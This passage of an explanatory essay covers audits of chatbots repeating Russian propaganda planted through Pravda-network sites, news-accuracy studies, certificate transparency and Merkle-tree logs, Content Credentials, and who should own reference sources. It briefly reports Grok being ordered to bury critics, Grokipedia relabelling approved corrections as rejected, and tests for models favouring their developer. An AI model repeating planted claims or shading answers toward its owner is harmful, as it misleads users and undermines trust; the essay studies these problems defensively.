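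Results were worse in a July 2026 study by Demos, a British think tank. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that Demos took 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, and put them to five models in English, French and German. In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, it discussed the subject without mentioning that the organisation was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT, and Mistral said that its raw model lacked the safeguards of its finished product. The results may therefore apply more to services that outside programmers build on cheap models than to the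 best-known chatbots.

*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard audit, found that Anthropic's Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in three of 20 answers to neutral or leading questions, citing Russian state-affiliated sites each time. In seven earlier audits, Claude had cited such sites 4% of the time. If the true rate were still 4%, three or more such answers out of 20 would occur by chance about one time in 23, and more often if answers about the same claim tend to go wrong together. This result is a reason to test again with more questions.

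All these audits measure what happens after someone asks about a planted claim, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people do. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. Alyukov and colleagues also think ordinary users rarely encounter such claims, and they suggest that AI companies publish aggregate data on what people ask.

### Ordinary news questions

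Chatbots make many mistakes about the news even without interference from propagandists. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest tests. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 public media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists then judged the answers.

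They found at least one significant fault in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem: 31% of answers had missing, misleading or wrong attributions, while 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini had serious sourcing faults in 72% of its answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, so the overall 31% is a poor guide to any one assistant.

The study was a larger repeat of one the BBC published in February 2025. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant faults fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of the new study, since the overall rate was 45%. The broadcasters have an interest in finding faults, because they were judging how AI companies treat broadcasters' work and want those companies to pay for it. However, an outsider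 can fairly easily confirm a wrong attribution.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Ho, Jurafsky and Zou, 2026) tested six models in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. The best got more than 90% right. When the researchers added a small falsehood to some of the questions, the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Someone who already half-believes a planted story is likely to ask questions that contain such falsehoods.

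### What a link protects against

A link lets a reader check whether a page supports an answer. When Claude stated that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying trying to cross the Tisza river to avoid the draft, it linked to an RT article that gave 45 deaths in total. A reader who opened the article could have caught the mistake, but would also have read a separate false claim about Ukrainian losses. NPR cites research that found the sources linked in Google's AI summaries did not support about one in nine factual claims.

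If the linked page is false, checking the answer against it only confirms the error. Claude also said that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers deserting after medical treatment in France. It linked to a Pravda site that made the same claim, but the story came from a fake video carrying the magazine's logo. A reader would have had to search *Le Point* itself to find out that the report was fake.

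Readers also cannot tell from the links which pages the system ignored or never found, so an answer can cite true reports and still give only one side. The links do not show what the model learned in training either.

### Defences

An AI company can rank sources so that its system gives more weight to a news agency than to an unknown website. Blocking the Pravda sites alone would not achieve much, because new ones keep appearing and the same stories remain available from the Russian outlets that supply them. Marc Faddoul, who runs the auditing group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that news reports exposing the sites also link to them, which could raise them in search results.

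Ranking works only if AI systems can reach good pages, but NewsGuard found in 2024 that 67% of top news sites asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Propagandists have a strong incentive to let crawlers in, so publishers who protect their work can unintentionally worsen a data void.

One solution is for publishers to license their articles to AI companies, which pay to use them for training or in answers. After their study, the EBU and other media groups began a campaign, "Facts In: Facts Out", which asks AI companies to use news only with permission and to pay for it.

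Permissions already seem to affect what chatbots cite. The BBC forbids unauthorised scraping and has threatened to sue over it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study by Ho and colleagues, reports that Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, despite no publicly known agreement with the broadcaster. GPT-5 did so in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-5 and Claude still answered at least 88% of the questions about US and Canadian news correctly before the researchers added falsehoods, presumably because other outlets carried the same facts. A licence probably matters most for stories that only one newspaper has investigated.

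A system can also decline to answer when the evidence is thin. NewsGuard's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) found that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions that chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%. By subtraction, correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Refusing more often again would prevent some falsehoods but would also deny true answers to people who had good reason to ask.

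A chatbot can often do better by describing the evidence behind a claim. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. Such a warning has to come early, but Meta AI presented the invented *Le Point* story as a real report and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

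### Who chooses the trusted sources

When an AI system prefers some sources to others, the company that makes it decides how to rate them. The company can use this power to keep out propaganda, but also to bury critics, as the order to Grok about Musk and Trump did. Wikipedia's editors rate sources too, but in public, where anyone can read the arguments and reply. Faddoul complains that chatbots' selection of sources is opaque, so a newspaper that disappears from their answers may never learn why.

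Rankings can also exclude good sources without anyone intending it. The models in the Stanford study averaged 79.3% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and at least 88.9% on those from each of the other five services. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Once, the BBC's Hindi report put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a model found a figure of 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%. A trusted list of mainly large English-language publishers would make such substitutions more common.

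An AI company could buy its ratings from an outside firm, so that the company writing the answers isn't also judging the sources. But the firm would then hold much of the power, and it could have its own conflicts of interest. NewsGuard sells its ratings and, according to its *Russia-Ukraine Disinformation Tracking Center*, licenses its data on Russian propaganda to the US State Department and US Cyber Command. It profits from concern about the problem it measures, which is a good reason for others to repeat its audits. AI companies could let outsiders check their choices by publishing their lists of sources with the reasons for each rating, though this would also show propagandists which of their sites had gone unnoticed.

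## Records that show when they have been altered

An AI company that published its list of trusted sources could later change an entry and deny the change, and nobody could prove otherwise without an old copy. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect any later change or deletion, even if they have kept only one short code. If people can see every alteration, it may matter less who owns a source. The best-tested such logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They came about after a company trusted to vouch for websites lost control of its records.

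### The break-in at DigiNotar

When someone opens Gmail, her browser must check that it has reached Google and not an impostor. Google's server sends a certificate, a file that ties its web address to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority has signed the file. The browser comes with a list of authorities it trusts, and any of them can vouch for any website. Users therefore depend on companies they have never heard of, which once included DigiNotar in the Netherlands.

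*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) investigated the break-in at the certificate company DigiNotar. An intruder got into its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Nine days later, a routine check found certificates that did not match the company's office records. DigiNotar cancelled the ones it could find, and by the end of July it thought it had contained the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticised the company for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities.

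DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's sites. In August attackers used it to impersonate Google to users at about 298,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They could probably read these users' traffic and collect their passwords. The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning he had seen in Chrome, Google's browser, which ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. DigiNotar was bankrupt three weeks later.

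The investigators found 531 false certificates but could not tell whether there were more. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with the logs, so finding nothing suspicious in them did not prove that nothing had happened. The Dutch government and the browser makers eventually rejected the company's genuine certificates along with the false ones.

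### Putting every certificate on public view

Google engineers proposed a remedy that doesn't rely on the authority's own records. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, described public logs that anyone can read and that only ever grow. Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* explains how a certificate now gets into them:

1. The authority checks that the applicant controls the web address, then sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several logs.
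2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate. Chrome and Apple's Safari reject certificates with fewer than two.
4. Organisations called monitors read the new entries and warn website owners about certificates they didn't ask for.

Someone with a false certificate for Google can either log it, where Google will see it, or leave it out of the logs and have most browsers refuse it. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, though. The certificate may work for a day before it appears in the logs, and then somebody has to notice it.

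Unauthorized certificates can sit in public logs for a long time before anyone notices them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that runs a service there for looking up website addresses. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare runs a log itself and alerts its customers to such certificates. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) acknowledges that its own system didn't raise alerts for numerical addresses and produced too many irrelevant alerts for staff to keep up with. Cloudflare also misfiled the first two reports from outsiders.

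Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare still called the discovery lucky, because most software that uses its lookup service doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left them out of the logs. Chrome has since tightened its rules, requiring authorities to log all their public website certificates by 15 June 2026, according to DigiCert (2026), another authority. But Chrome's rule would have had little effect on Fina, which Microsoft trusted but Chrome did not.

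### How one short code can stand for a million records

The logs use a hash function called SHA-256, which turns any file into a 32-byte code, or hash. The slightest change to the file gives a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A log could publish a single hash of its whole contents, but then anyone checking one certificate would have to download everything. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in pairs. Take a log with four records, and let a, b, c and d be their hashes. The log joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, then does the same with the two results:

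$$p=H(a,b),\qquad q=H(c,d),\qquad \text{root}=H(p,q)$$

Changing any record changes its hash, then the hash above it, and finally the root.

The operator can prove to a reader that record 2 is in the log by sending her only a and q, without showing her the other three records. She hashes record 2 herself to get b, combines it with a to get p, and combines p with q. If the result matches the log's published root, the log contains record 2 exactly as she has it.

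Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof needs two hashes for four records, three for eight, and 20 for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. So a proof for one record among a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the hashes would take about 32 million bytes.

A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, reveals deletions. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* uses a log that grows from three records to four. When it had three, its root was H(p, c), and a monitor saved that value. Now the operator sends the monitor p, c and d, and the monitor makes two checks:

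$$H(p,c)=\text{old root},\qquad H(p,H(c,d))=\text{new root}$$

If both hold, the first three records are unchanged and the only difference is the one at the end.

Suppose instead that the operator deletes record 2 and adds records 4 and 5, so the log now holds records 1, 3, 4 and 5. The left half of the old tree was H(a, b), but the left half of the new one is H(a, c). The operator has to send one value for the left half that fits both roots, and no such value exists. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, this check needs at most 21 hashes for a million records.

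Detecting a change depends on somebody having kept the old root. If nobody did, the operator can change a record, recalculate the tree and publish a new root that looks valid. The LOCKSS libraries detect damage by comparing whole copies of a document, while a monitor can detect it with a 32-byte root.

### When a log shows different people different versions

A dishonest log operator can keep two trees. The operator could show users in Iran a tree that contains a false Google certificate and show Google one without it. Each tree would grow properly, and everyone's own proofs would work.

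A log that shows two people different versions of its records can be caught if they compare roots. The log signs both roots, so two different roots for the same number of records are evidence of cheating that anyone can verify. Researchers have proposed "gossip" systems in which browsers and monitors would routinely share the roots they have seen. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody ever standardised or deployed one, and that Certificate Transparency still has no mechanism for catching a log that cheats in this way.

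Browsers have partial defences. They require two timestamps, so an attack would need two corrupt logs, but Kong and colleagues point out that the authority picks which approved logs to use, and a corrupt authority could pick corrupt logs. Chrome also checks a small share of the timestamps its users receive. If it checked one in 10,000 (an invented figure), an attack as big as the one in Iran would probably trigger dozens of checks, but an attack on a single dissident would almost certainly trigger none.

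A newer approach uses witnesses, outside parties that follow a log and countersign its root only if it is consistent with the last one they signed. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that users can rely on these countersignatures to protect themselves from a log that shows different versions to different users. The strength of this protection depends on how many signatures the user's software requires. If it requires three signatures from five witnesses, a dishonest log operator needs to corrupt only one witness. That witness signs both versions, and two of the four honest witnesses sign each. If the software requires four signatures, the operator has to corrupt three witnesses.

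Witnesses also help people who can't check what they are shown against what others are shown. A June 2026 post on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds such logs, gives the example of the iPhone in the San Bernardino case, which the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock. A phone in police custody can't compare the data it receives with what other phones receive, but it can reject an update that lacks the witnesses' signatures. Apple would have to build that rule into its software.

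So far much of this work depends on goodwill. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes its witnesses, which are still for testing, as a courtesy to other developers. Chrome may give witnesses a permanent role as it prepares for quantum computers. Signatures that can resist those computers are much larger than today's, and Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a programme to deal with the extra size. The draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design. The authority logs everything it issues, outsiders countersign the log, and each certificate carries proof that it is already in the log instead of a promise to add it. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) invited organisations to apply from July 2026 to countersign logs in tests.

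### Recordings as a backstop

The philosopher Regina Rini gave a reason to want similar protection for photographs, audio and video. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), she argued that recordings support people's trust in one another's word in two ways. A recording can correct a false account, as when a politician denies a remark and a journalist plays the tape. Knowing that a recording may exist also gives people a reason to be careful and honest about what they report, which makes their word more reliable even about events that no one filmed.

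If convincing fakes become common, both effects weaken. A liar can dismiss a real tape as fake, and a witness has less reason to fear being caught. So on Rini's account, the damage extends well beyond the people a particular fake deceives.

People forged photographs long before AI, though, and trust in photographs survived. There is also some experimental evidence that video was still hard to deny. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether American politicians could escape a scandal by calling the report of it misinformation. This worked fairly well against written reports but hardly at all against video. They ran the experiments before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a sentence, so the result may no longer hold.

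### Content Credentials

The main attempt to protect recordings is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a statement to each file that records what made it, usually when it was made, and what edits or AI tools were involved. The statement includes a hash of the image or video, and the camera or program signs the statement with a cryptographic key. Editing software can add another signed statement that refers to the earlier one. If someone changes the image or video without adding a new statement, it no longer matches the hash.

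Certificate authorities vouch for the keys, as they do for websites, and the coalition keeps a list of the authorities it accepts. The signature normally belongs to the company that made the camera or program, so it is weak evidence of whether the photographer is honest.

In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken, by using a function that blends a new shot with an image already on the memory card. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates, so honest photographers lost their proof too, much as DigiNotar's honest customers had.

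Anyone can also remove the statement, and many websites do so automatically when they compress an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted an AI-made video carrying Content Credentials on eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tested several platforms that year with 516 posts of AI-made material, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30%. Both tests measured what viewers were told. A platform may keep the data without showing it, but for someone scrolling through videos that has much the same effect as removing it.

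Most genuine pictures have no credentials, and most platforms don't display credentials, so a missing one is very weak evidence that a picture is fake. A valid credential is stronger evidence, but only of what it covers. A camera can sign an authentic photograph of a screen showing a fake, and a genuine picture of a protest can appear with the wrong date and city. Credentials would help most with Rini's first function, when a journalist or a court has the original file and somebody disputes it.

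### What the owner can still do

A tamper-evident log reduces an owner's power. Grokipedia relabelled many approved corrections as rejected, and researchers had to work this out from what was left on the site. With a log whose roots outsiders had saved, anyone could have proved the relabelling in minutes. But the log would not have made Grok resume reviewing corrections during the months when it had stopped.

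A log also doesn't show whether a record is true, because a falsified inflation figure will match its hash just as an accurate one would.

An owner can also switch a log off. Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, planned to shut down its older logs completely on 28 February 2026, after moving to a newer design. This does little harm because old certificates expire, but a newspaper's archive stays useful for much longer. The hashes still help if someone else has a copy. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, Valsorda (2026) reported taking another log offline and leaving its contents as a torrent, a form of file-sharing in which users pass copies to one another. Someone who kept the last root can check such a copy without trusting whoever supplied it. A doctor who found a volunteer's copy of a deleted CDC page had to trust the volunteers, but she could have checked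 the copy in the same way if the CDC had published a root while the page was up.

Somebody also has to decide which logs and keys count, and for websites that is mostly the companies that make browsers. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) explains that Chrome expects a log to be available 99% of the time and its contents always to be consistent. These rules are sensible, and Chrome's staff continually check that logs follow them, but Google both runs logs and makes the browser that enforces the rules. Kong and colleagues count six organisations that operate all the logs in use and 13 that run monitors.

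Other software copies Chrome's choices. *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025) describes how a misconfigured library for checking the logs, not an attack, made Android apps from banks, McDonald's and others crash on opening for tens of millions of users.

Kong and colleagues note that new EU rules require browsers to trust authorities that governments have approved. The rules also limit how far browser makers can go in removing unsafe ones. This would protect a European authority from an arbitrary decision by Google, but it could also keep a compromised authority like DigiNotar on the list for longer.

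## Who should own reference sources: the options compared

The EU's certificate rules protect certificate authorities from Google by giving governments more say over browsers. Any choice of owner involves a similar trade-off, because somebody has to hold each control right and may misuse it.

| Source | Who can edit and delete | Who funds it and appoints staff | Who can restrict access or permit copying | How it failed or came under attack | What limited the damage |
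|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia | xAI, through Grok | xAI | xAI, though Wikipedia's licence covers articles adapted from it | Ignored readers' corrections for five months | Outside researchers exposed the stoppage, and readers could use Wikipedia |
| Croatian Wikipedia | Almost anyone edits; administrators delete | Mostly donors; editors choose administrators | Anyone may read and copy | A clique slanted it for about a decade | Volunteers from other editions removed the clique |
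| INDEC, Argentina | Its staff, under government pressure | The government | The government can withhold data | Published false inflation figures | Economists had their own price data, and employees spoke out |
| US statistics and health pages | Agency staff, under political appointees | Congress funds them; the president nominates senior officials | Agencies can withdraw pages; anyone may copy published figures | Agencies removed pages, and the president dismissed the jobs commissioner | Judges ordered pages restored, and volunteers had copies |
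| Internet Archive | The Archive | Donors, grants and library fees; the charity hires staff | Website owners can block it; the Archive limits bulk downloads | Lawsuits, hackers and publishers' blocks | The stored pages survived, and other libraries hold some copies |
| Meta's fact-checks | Fact-checkers write verdicts; Meta can remove labels | Meta and grant-makers; fact-checkers hire staff | Meta controls the labels; fact-checkers set copying terms | Meta ended the US programme | Fact-checkers still had their own websites |
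| Community Notes | Volunteers and AI systems write notes; raters decide which appear | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, which publishes the code and data | Opponents organised votes against notes | Outsiders can recalculate every score |
| Certificate logs | Operators add records but cannot secretly change them | The six organisations that run them | Anyone may read them; browser makers decide which logs count | Unauthorised certificates sat unnoticed for more than a year | The records were public, so outsiders eventually found them |

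In most of these cases, the people who limited the damage had their own copy or evidence, and the source's owner could not dismiss them, but they often acted late. The table can't show which kind of owner fails least often, because it leaves out failures that nobody noticed, such as an owner carefully distorting a source for decades.

Research on forests, fisheries and irrigation gives no simple answer either. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003), by Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, notes that governments, communities and private firms have each succeeded at managing shared resources in some cases and failed in others.

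### Why facts need protection from power

Facts are more fragile than theories, as the political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued in *Truth and Politics* (1967). If a tyrant burned every geometry book, someone could probably prove the theorems again. But Soviet history books left out Leon Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution, and if every other record of it had disappeared, no one could have recovered it by reasoning.

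Arendt also worried about free countries, where people often treat unwelcome facts as opinions. One of her examples was France's collapse before the German army in 1940. If one side of a debate treats an event like that as opinion, the two sides no longer agree on the facts they are debating.

In the last part of the essay, reprinted in *Between Past and Future*, she saw some protection in institutions outside the struggle for power, namely courts and universities. Governments support them, yet judges and scholars have repeatedly reached conclusions that governments disliked. She thought if the press ever became a true "fourth branch of government", it would need even more careful protection than the courts.

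Arendt didn't think it mattered much whether a university was public or private, since either could exist only with the government's good will. That is a problem for any plan that relies on ownership alone. She observed that constitutional governments had accepted their need for institutions they did not control, but she did not explain what would keep a government from abandoning that view once the facts damaged it.

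Her own evidence suggests a partial answer, which is that every copy officials missed made the past harder to rewrite. The writer of a 1935 Soviet memorandum wondered whether to confiscate a whole journal issue because it contained an article by Trotsky. Old speeches and books by other disgraced leaders raised the same problem.

### State ownership with legal independence

Only a state can do certain jobs, such as running a census. Supporters of public ownership want to keep that power while stopping ministers from deciding the results, as the UN's principles for official statistics recommend. Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* notes that some people cite the BBC as a high-quality public news service that does not face ordinary market competition.

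The main objection to public ownership is that a government can break or repeal the law that restrains it. Argentina's inflation index lost its independence in about a year, even though the law kept its price data confidential. Public ownership can also displace local systems that worked. Hess and Ostrom describe how many developing countries nationalised forests and water in the second half of the twentieth century. Local rules limiting their use often lost legal force, but governments lacked the money and staff to keep people out. The results were usually worse than under local control. A government that took over a volunteer encyclopedia and then cut its budget might do similar harm.

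The best reply is that some sources have no substitute. Argentina's private economists could show that the inflation figures were false, but they could not have run a census. Legal protection is also useful even if a determined government can eventually defeat it, because it slows the government down and makes interference easier to see.

Some safeguards would help more than a general promise of independence. A government could guarantee the office's budget for several years and let its head challenge a dismissal in court. The office could publish as much of its underlying data as confidentiality allows. A minister could still stop publication, but people would notice.

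Independence does not guarantee that people will believe the office. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, a law review essay, points out that some African-American communities distrusted advice to take the Covid-19 vaccine because medical institutions had excluded and experimented on them. The essay recommends bringing excluded groups into expert institutions and listening to their concerns. This is slow, but an official figure can't settle an argument if much of the public rejects the office that produced it.

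### Competing private owners

*Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) makes the economic case for many independent owners. If owners have different interests, one may publish a story that another would bury. Competition may also push companies to invest in prompt and accurate reporting.

Suppose five companies have different owners, and each owner independently has a 50% chance of burying a particular scandal. The chance that all five bury it is about 3% (0.5⁵). If one person bought all five companies, the chance would rise to 50%. It would also be 50% if the owners stayed separate but all had the same reason to bury the story. The protection therefore depends on the owners having different interests.

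Private owners aren't necessarily independent of the government, either. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2005) models how a government can influence the news without censorship by keeping a "cozy" relationship with the media. The law review essay describes something similar at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg deferred to health experts during the Biden administration, then replaced American fact-checkers with users' notes after the 2024 election. The essay argues that this happened because platforms justify their decisions in whatever way the people in power currently value.

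An owner's power also depends on what other sources people have and how strong the state is. According to the same essay, Facebook had great influence over what people believed in Myanmar, where users had few other sources and the state was weak. Elon Musk, who owns X, had much less power in Brazil. When X ignored court orders to remove accounts, Brazil blocked it nationwide, and Musk eventually gave way.

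A more basic weakness of competition is that it rewards companies for giving readers what they want, so more of it may not help if readers want bias. Gentzkow and Shapiro accept this, but they warn against using it to justify concentrating the media in state-controlled or regulated companies. Their warning is sensible, since a single official broadcaster could mislead everyone in the same direction. But private companies still have little reason to produce expensive records, such as unemployment figures, that competitors can repeat for free, so competition is better suited to interpreting those figures than to measuring unemployment.

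### Charities and commons

In a 1968 essay, the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined herdsmen sharing a pasture. Each gains by adding another animal, so together they ruin the land. Hardin saw only two remedies, private property and government control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that many real communities had found a third, which was to make and enforce their own rules. Some of their fisheries and irrigation systems lasted a very long time.

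No single set of rules explained their success, but Ostrom found eight features that most of the lasting systems shared. Hess and Ostrom (2007) list them:

- clear boundaries
- rules that suit local needs
- a chance for the people affected to help change the rules
- outside authorities that respect the community's right to make rules
- monitoring of members' behaviour by the community itself
- penalties that increase with the seriousness or number of offences
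- cheap ways to settle disputes
- several layers of organisation, with smaller groups inside larger ones

Wikipedia has most of these features, so the capture of its Croatian edition by a clique is a useful test of them. Monitoring failed because the clique had appointed its own investigators, and disputes went unsettled because the central complaints system did not work. The extra layer of organisation eventually helped, when volunteers from other editions stepped in. But Ostrom's list also includes respect for a community's right to govern itself, and the Wikimedia Foundation's reluctance to interfere, which fits that principle, helped the clique stay in power.

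Hess and Ostrom cautioned that the principles came from studies of small, homogeneous systems, and left open whether they applied to large ones such as shared knowledge. *The Unfolding of the Knowledge Commons* (Hess, 2012) reported that researchers had still not tested the principles of local commons on global ones. The principles are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a guarantee.

Knowledge also differs from fish in that any number of people can read the same article, whereas one person's catch leaves less for everybody else. The usual dangers to shared knowledge are that someone restricts access to it, that bad material degrades it, or that nobody maintains it. Server capacity and editors' time are still limited, which is one reason to charge AI companies for heavy use, as Wikimedia Enterprise does.

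A charity can still put too much at risk in one place, as the lawsuit over the Internet Archive's old music recordings showed. It could reduce this risk by putting each collection in a legally separate body and giving full copies to other libraries. Neither step would replace the staff and money needed to keep saving new web pages.

### Many owners and the right to copy

A different approach is to spread a source among many owners, so that nobody has to trust any of them completely. Suppose five sources each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

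$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+5(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5\approx 0.94$$

If all five sources copy one original, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single source. The calculations below cover partial copying and the case where someone captures a source and makes it always give the wrong answer.

| Five sources | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independent | 94% |
| Two copy the same original, three are independent | 90% |
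| Three or more copy the same original | 80% |
| One captured, four independent | 82% |
| Two captured, three independent | 51% |
| Three captured | 0% |

Among five sources, three copies are enough to cancel the benefit of a majority vote, because they always form the majority. Copies can have different owners and still share the same mistakes, as newspapers do when they all report the same household survey. So the number of original investigations matters more than the number of owners. Adding sources also makes the majority less accurate when each source is wrong more often than right. If five independent sources are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

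A right to copy a record helps it survive but doesn't make it more accurate. People therefore need many copies, plus a few separate measurements to test whether the original was right.

A check on a reference source can be much smaller than the source itself, which matters because nobody will pay for five censuses. Cavallo exposed Argentina's false inflation figures with prices from one supermarket's website. A sample survey could catch a census that was badly wrong about a city's population, but perhaps not one that was off by 1%.

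Copies also have no effect if readers don't find them, as the neglected Serbo-Croatian edition of Wikipedia showed. Search engines and chatbots send people to sources, so the owners of those services keep much of the power over what people read, even when anyone may copy a source.

### Choosing the source that flatters

When there are many sources, people may pick the one that agrees with them. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014), in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, found that American households in the early twentieth century preferred like-minded news, and that newspapers used their politics to set themselves apart from competitors. Arendt thought liars had an advantage here, because they can shape their "facts" to fit what an audience expects, while real events are often surprising.

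AI advisers could make this worse. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people who rely on different AI models may split into groups that can't agree on risks. It suggests having AI systems reason from a shared body of knowledge that people could inspect.

Rival interpreters can use the same primary records. The consultancy Qualy, for example, recalculated Argentina's inflation using published weights that the government had postponed adopting. People could then agree on the size of the gap between the official and recalculated figures while arguing about whether the government should have changed the index. This required more than one interpreter, but they could all use the same published weights.

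This arrangement works best if the body that keeps the record doesn't also campaign over what the record means. Arendt noted that people have good reason to distrust someone whose facts always suit his own side. A statistics office can publish the unemployment rate and its methods, then leave newspapers to argue about whether the government deserves credit.

People can still use a shared record selectively. Two newspapers can pick different true figures from the same unemployment report. But a reader who sees both can check that both are true, and each newspaper's critics can point to what it left out. The larger danger is that a record becomes more valuable to capture when everybody depends on it.

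### Who would run the new proposals

Several current proposals would build new reference sources or open up AI systems that serve the same purpose. Their supporters have mostly focused on what the tools would do, so some of the ownership arrangements below are only the most likely options.

| Proposal | Who might pay | Who might govern | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written notes, ratings and source tracing | Platforms, foundations or professional users | The company or charity running the tool | By controlling the default ratings, or launching a rival that favours its friends |
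| A "full epistemic stack" | Foundations, libraries and governments | Several libraries using common formats | By flooding it with false endorsements, or controlling the summary most people see |
| Publicly owned AI | Taxpayers | An independent public board | By appointing the board, cutting its budget or changing the model's instructions |
| Legal duties of disclosure | AI companies, and taxpayers who fund the regulator | Lawmakers and a regulator | By lobbying for exemptions, or enforcing the law only against critics |

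Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools that AI could make possible. They would attach notes to misleading material across the web, highlight misleading rhetoric, record how reliable public figures have been, test AI systems for honesty, and trace claims back to their evidence. Forethought estimates that checking a tweet-length post might cost one to ten cents. Checking every sentence for a single reader would cost at least $1, and perhaps hundreds of dollars, per hour of reading.

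A check costs far less per reader when many readers share it. If 10,000 people read the same pages, a $100 check costs one cent each. This favours a few large services whose ratings everyone reuses, and the owner of such a service could damage a newspaper just by rating it unfairly. Forethought expects that most people won't seek these tools out, so it suggests building them into social networks and browsers. That might get more people to use them, but it would give more power to companies that already have a lot.

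Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources they trust on controversial subjects. This would make users less dependent on the operator, but someone in an echo chamber could choose sources that confirm everything she believes. A compromise would be to show her the rating based on her chosen sources beside one based on a wider range. Forethought recognises that unreliable people will attack the ratings or create rival tools, and it considers openness about methods essential. That would let experts expose a biased rating, although most readers would still see only the score.

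Its tests of AI systems seem easier to spread among several owners. One checks whether a model favours its developer by asking about the same situation twice and changing only the organisation involved. For example, a tester could describe a safety failure at xAI, then the identical failure at a competitor, and compare how harshly Grok judges them. Universities, newspapers and charities could each run their own version without the developer's help. They should keep some questions secret so that companies can't train their models to pass.

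The "full epistemic stack" is a broader plan that would record observations and who made them, link claims to their evidence and to counterarguments, and let different services judge what to believe. Many organisations could store the records, perhaps including several that work like public libraries. People could reject one service's judgement and still use the same records, much as rival newspapers use the same unemployment figures. The plan's supporters think the hardest part may be getting people to use it. They would also have to decide whose endorsements count, since one person with a thousand accounts could otherwise look like a consensus.

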